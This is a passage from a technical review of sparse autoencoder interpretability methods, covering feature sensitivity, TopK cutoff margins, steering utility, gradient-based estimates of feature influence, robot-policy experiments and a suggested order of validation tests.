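One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption. If a dictionary has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the sparsity penalty favors using only the algebra feature on algebra texts, so the mathematics feature doesn't fire on them. This fits the finding that features in larger dictionaries were less sensitive. Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with about a million, and the decline remained after adjusting for frequency. When a feature fails, it is worth checking which other features fire on the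 texts it missed.

### Losing features at the TopK cutoff

In a TopK autoencoder, a feature can also fail to fire because other features outrank it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tested this by rewording texts while keeping their meaning and checking which features still fired. In GPT-2 dictionaries, increasing the number of features allowed to fire per input from 32 to 128 reduced the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497. Changing the dictionary's size had almost no effect.

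This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries and higher in dictionaries with a higher L0, but the two studies measured different things. The GPT-2 study counted a feature as rare if it fired on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, far above the average of about 0.01% in a million-feature dictionary with an L0 of 107. Each input in that study was also the average of a whole text's activations instead of a single token. Because the frequency limits were fixed, raising the number of places changed which features counted as rare.

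A fairer comparison keeps the ratio of places to features constant. The sensitivity of rare features was 0.650 with 32 places for 3,072 features and 0.585 with 128 places for 12,288 features, a smaller drop than the one above.

The study's most useful result for selection is that firings are much more likely to disappear after rewording when their active margin, the amount by which a feature's value exceeds the cutoff for the top $k$, is small. Among the firings closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. One feature in the last of 128 places was only 0.022 above the cutoff, and after rewording it fell to rank 155 and no longer fired.

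Computing the margin by which a feature's activations exceed the cutoff requires no labels or reworded texts, so a researcher can do it in the same pass as the other firing statistics. If most of a feature's firings barely clear the cutoff, its absence from a text is weak evidence about the text's meaning. In a rewording test, a feature for one particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase replaces that word, so a low score counts against a feature only if the paraphrase kept the feature's apparent meaning.

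### Interpretability and steering

Testing influence requires a different kind of method, commonly steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations and observes how the output changes. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether dictionaries with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 dictionaries of about 16,000 features each on three language models, covering five autoencoder types and six levels of L0.

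A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contained the intended concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. To compare it with the average interpretability score, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which counts how often two measures put a pair of dictionaries in the same order:

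$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

This formula, which applies when there are no ties, gave 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so about 65% of pairs were in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest for the sparsest dictionaries (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and absent or slightly negative at an L0 of 520 or more.

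The comparison is between whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show how well an individual feature's interpretability predicts its effect. When Paulo, Mallen and their co-authors looked at individual features, they found that those whose firing was easier to predict had effects on the output that were slightly harder to explain.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to find features that steer well. They amplify one feature and measure the change in the model's confidence in its most likely next token:

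$$\Delta C = \ln p_{\text{top}}^{\text{before}} - \ln p_{\text{top}}^{\text{after}}.$$

If the highest probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the change is −0.47. Features with a large change in either direction are candidates. Selecting features this way needs no labels, and it raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. The researchers tried several subsets of features and kept the best for each dictionary, which probably exaggerates the gain. Among the selected features alone, tau fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. For steering a model, testing each feature's effect is better than choosing the most readable features.

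### Why activations can't determine influence

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why no statistic of observed activations can replace an intervention. In its simplest example, the activation vector has two entries that are always equal on real text, and the output depends only on the second. A feature that reads the first entry predicts the output perfectly, but adding 1 to that entry does not change the output.

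More data of the same kind would not help. Suppose the output is

$$F_c(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + c\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

On real text, $x_1 - x_2$ is zero, so the output is the same for every value of $c$. But adding 1 to the first entry changes the output by $c$, which could be 0, 100 or −100, so the observations don't determine the size or sign of the effect. The same problem arises whenever an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary naturally. This is almost unavoidable in a small sample, since the activations from eleven prompts can vary along at most ten directions out of several thousand.

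A researcher who has the model itself can do better, because the gradient of the output shows how it responds to a small change in any direction. One backward pass per prompt is enough to estimate the effects of all features. Let $g_i = d_i^\top \nabla F$ be the slope of the output along feature $i$'s decoder direction. Switching the feature off at one token changes the output by about $-z_i\,g_i$. Averaged over tokens, the estimate is

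$$-\,m_i\,\bar g_i \;-\; \operatorname{cov}(z_i, g_i),$$

where $m_i$ is the feature's overall mean activation and $\bar g_i$ is the average slope.

The firing statistics determine only one part of this formula, the overall mean, which is a factor in the first term. Ranking features by overall mean would match ranking them by influence if every feature had the same slope and the covariance were zero. But the covariance was larger than the first term for a substantial share of the features that Guo and colleagues examined.

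In tests on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks such as naming a country's capital or language, the gradient estimate matched the real effect of small steering steps almost exactly. When the steps were as large as a feature's maximum activation, the estimate still had the right sign for nearly every feature. At five times that size, it was off by more than half of its own value for most features, so the effect of a large intervention has to be measured by running it.

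When they switched off single features, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A regression of the output on the feature was right in only 17% to 35%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the regression, which used the feature's activation only at the last token. In three of the four models, it predicted almost no effect for about a third of the features, mostly because they never fired at that token, and a prediction of exactly zero counted as wrong.

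The gradient was also better for choosing features. Ranking by gradient put the feature with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task. Ranking by a statistical measure of feature importance did so in 3, and ranking by regression coefficient did so in 1.

All these rankings used the model's score for a known correct answer, whereas label-free rankings use only activations. The theoretical argument also applies to label-free rankings, since statistics that ignore the output contain even less information about what an intervention would do. But the measured gaps may differ, because Guo and colleagues didn't test firing frequency or activation strength on general text.

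The gradient can be computed without labels if the researcher chooses an output that doesn't require a correct answer, such as the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. If a feature raises the output on some prompts and lowers it on others, its estimates can cancel out when averaged, so the researcher averages their absolute values instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original prediction, a common measure of how much the whole prediction changes, can't serve as the output because its gradient is zero before anything has changed, which would make every feature's estimate zero.

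### Testing rankings on robot policies

One study has directly tested whether label-free rankings find influential features outside language. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They needed a ranking to decide which features to test because a movement has no words from which to guess a feature's meaning, and every intervention requires running the robot through a whole task.

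Their preferred ranking starts from the robot's behavior. An algorithm finds the key points of the arm's path, the smallest set that reproduces the path closely when joined by straight lines. A clustering step groups these moments into recurring events, such as grasping an object, by combining the camera images, the robot's state and the progress through the task. Nobody has to label the events. Jin and colleagues then compared four ways of choosing features:

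| Ranking | Features it favors |
|---|---|
| Event-aligned | Activation spikes, rises or falls at an event |
| Window-mean | High average activation around events |
| Task-mean | High average activation throughout the task |
| Random | Any feature that fires at least once and is not among the top features of the other rankings |

The task-mean ranking orders features by overall mean activation, the method used in some of the vision studies described earlier. The event-aligned score first subtracts the average activation around each event, so a feature can't rank highly just by being strongly active all the time.

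On OpenVLA, the event-aligned ranking found the features with the strongest effects, and changing a single one measurably reduced the robot's success rate. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the part of the model that processes images and language barely responded to changes in single features. The part that generates movements failed when the changed features came from nearly any ranking except the random one. The rankings did find influential features in that part, but the test results barely showed which ranking was best.

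The size of the edits may explain some of this. Multiplying a feature's activation by $\alpha$ changes the model's activations by $(\alpha - 1)\,z_i\,d_i$, so the same multiplier produces a larger change for a more active feature. Ranking by average activation therefore selects the features that receive the largest edits. A researcher would have to compare edits of equal length to find out whether these features have more influence relative to the size of the edit.

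The study also shows why a test of a feature should not replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Doing so in the last layer tested reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 68% to 35%, even though the reconstruction explained 99.5% of the variance. In the other three layers tested, the robot almost never succeeded. This damage would have made any feature seem to matter, so Jin and colleagues kept the original activations and added only the change caused by editing the feature.

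### An order for the tests

The tests below are ordered for finding readable features. If the goal is only to change a model's behavior, it makes more sense to start with the fourth test, because a feature that influences behavior may fail the first three.

1. Score each feature again with newly drawn examples. If the scores change greatly, the measurement is unreliable, and it is too early to judge the features. More draws or more examples per draw may help.
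2. Compare the shortlist with random features that passed the same filters, and with features from a network with random weights. If it scores no higher than the random features, the ranking has added nothing. If it scores no higher than the random network, the patterns may come from the data and not from anything the model learned.
3. Generate new texts that resemble each feature's examples and check whether it fires. A failure means that the feature covers less than its examples suggest. The description should become narrower, or the researcher should study the feature together with those that fire on the missed texts.
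4. Estimate each feature's effect from the gradient. A value near zero suggests that small changes to the feature hardly affect the chosen output. It may still affect other outputs or matter under larger changes, and it can still be useful for describing data.
5. Intervene on the features that remain, and on random features with edits of the same length. If the effects are similar, the model is probably reacting to the disturbance and not to what the feature represents. If the output becomes incoherent in both cases, the edits are too large to test anything.
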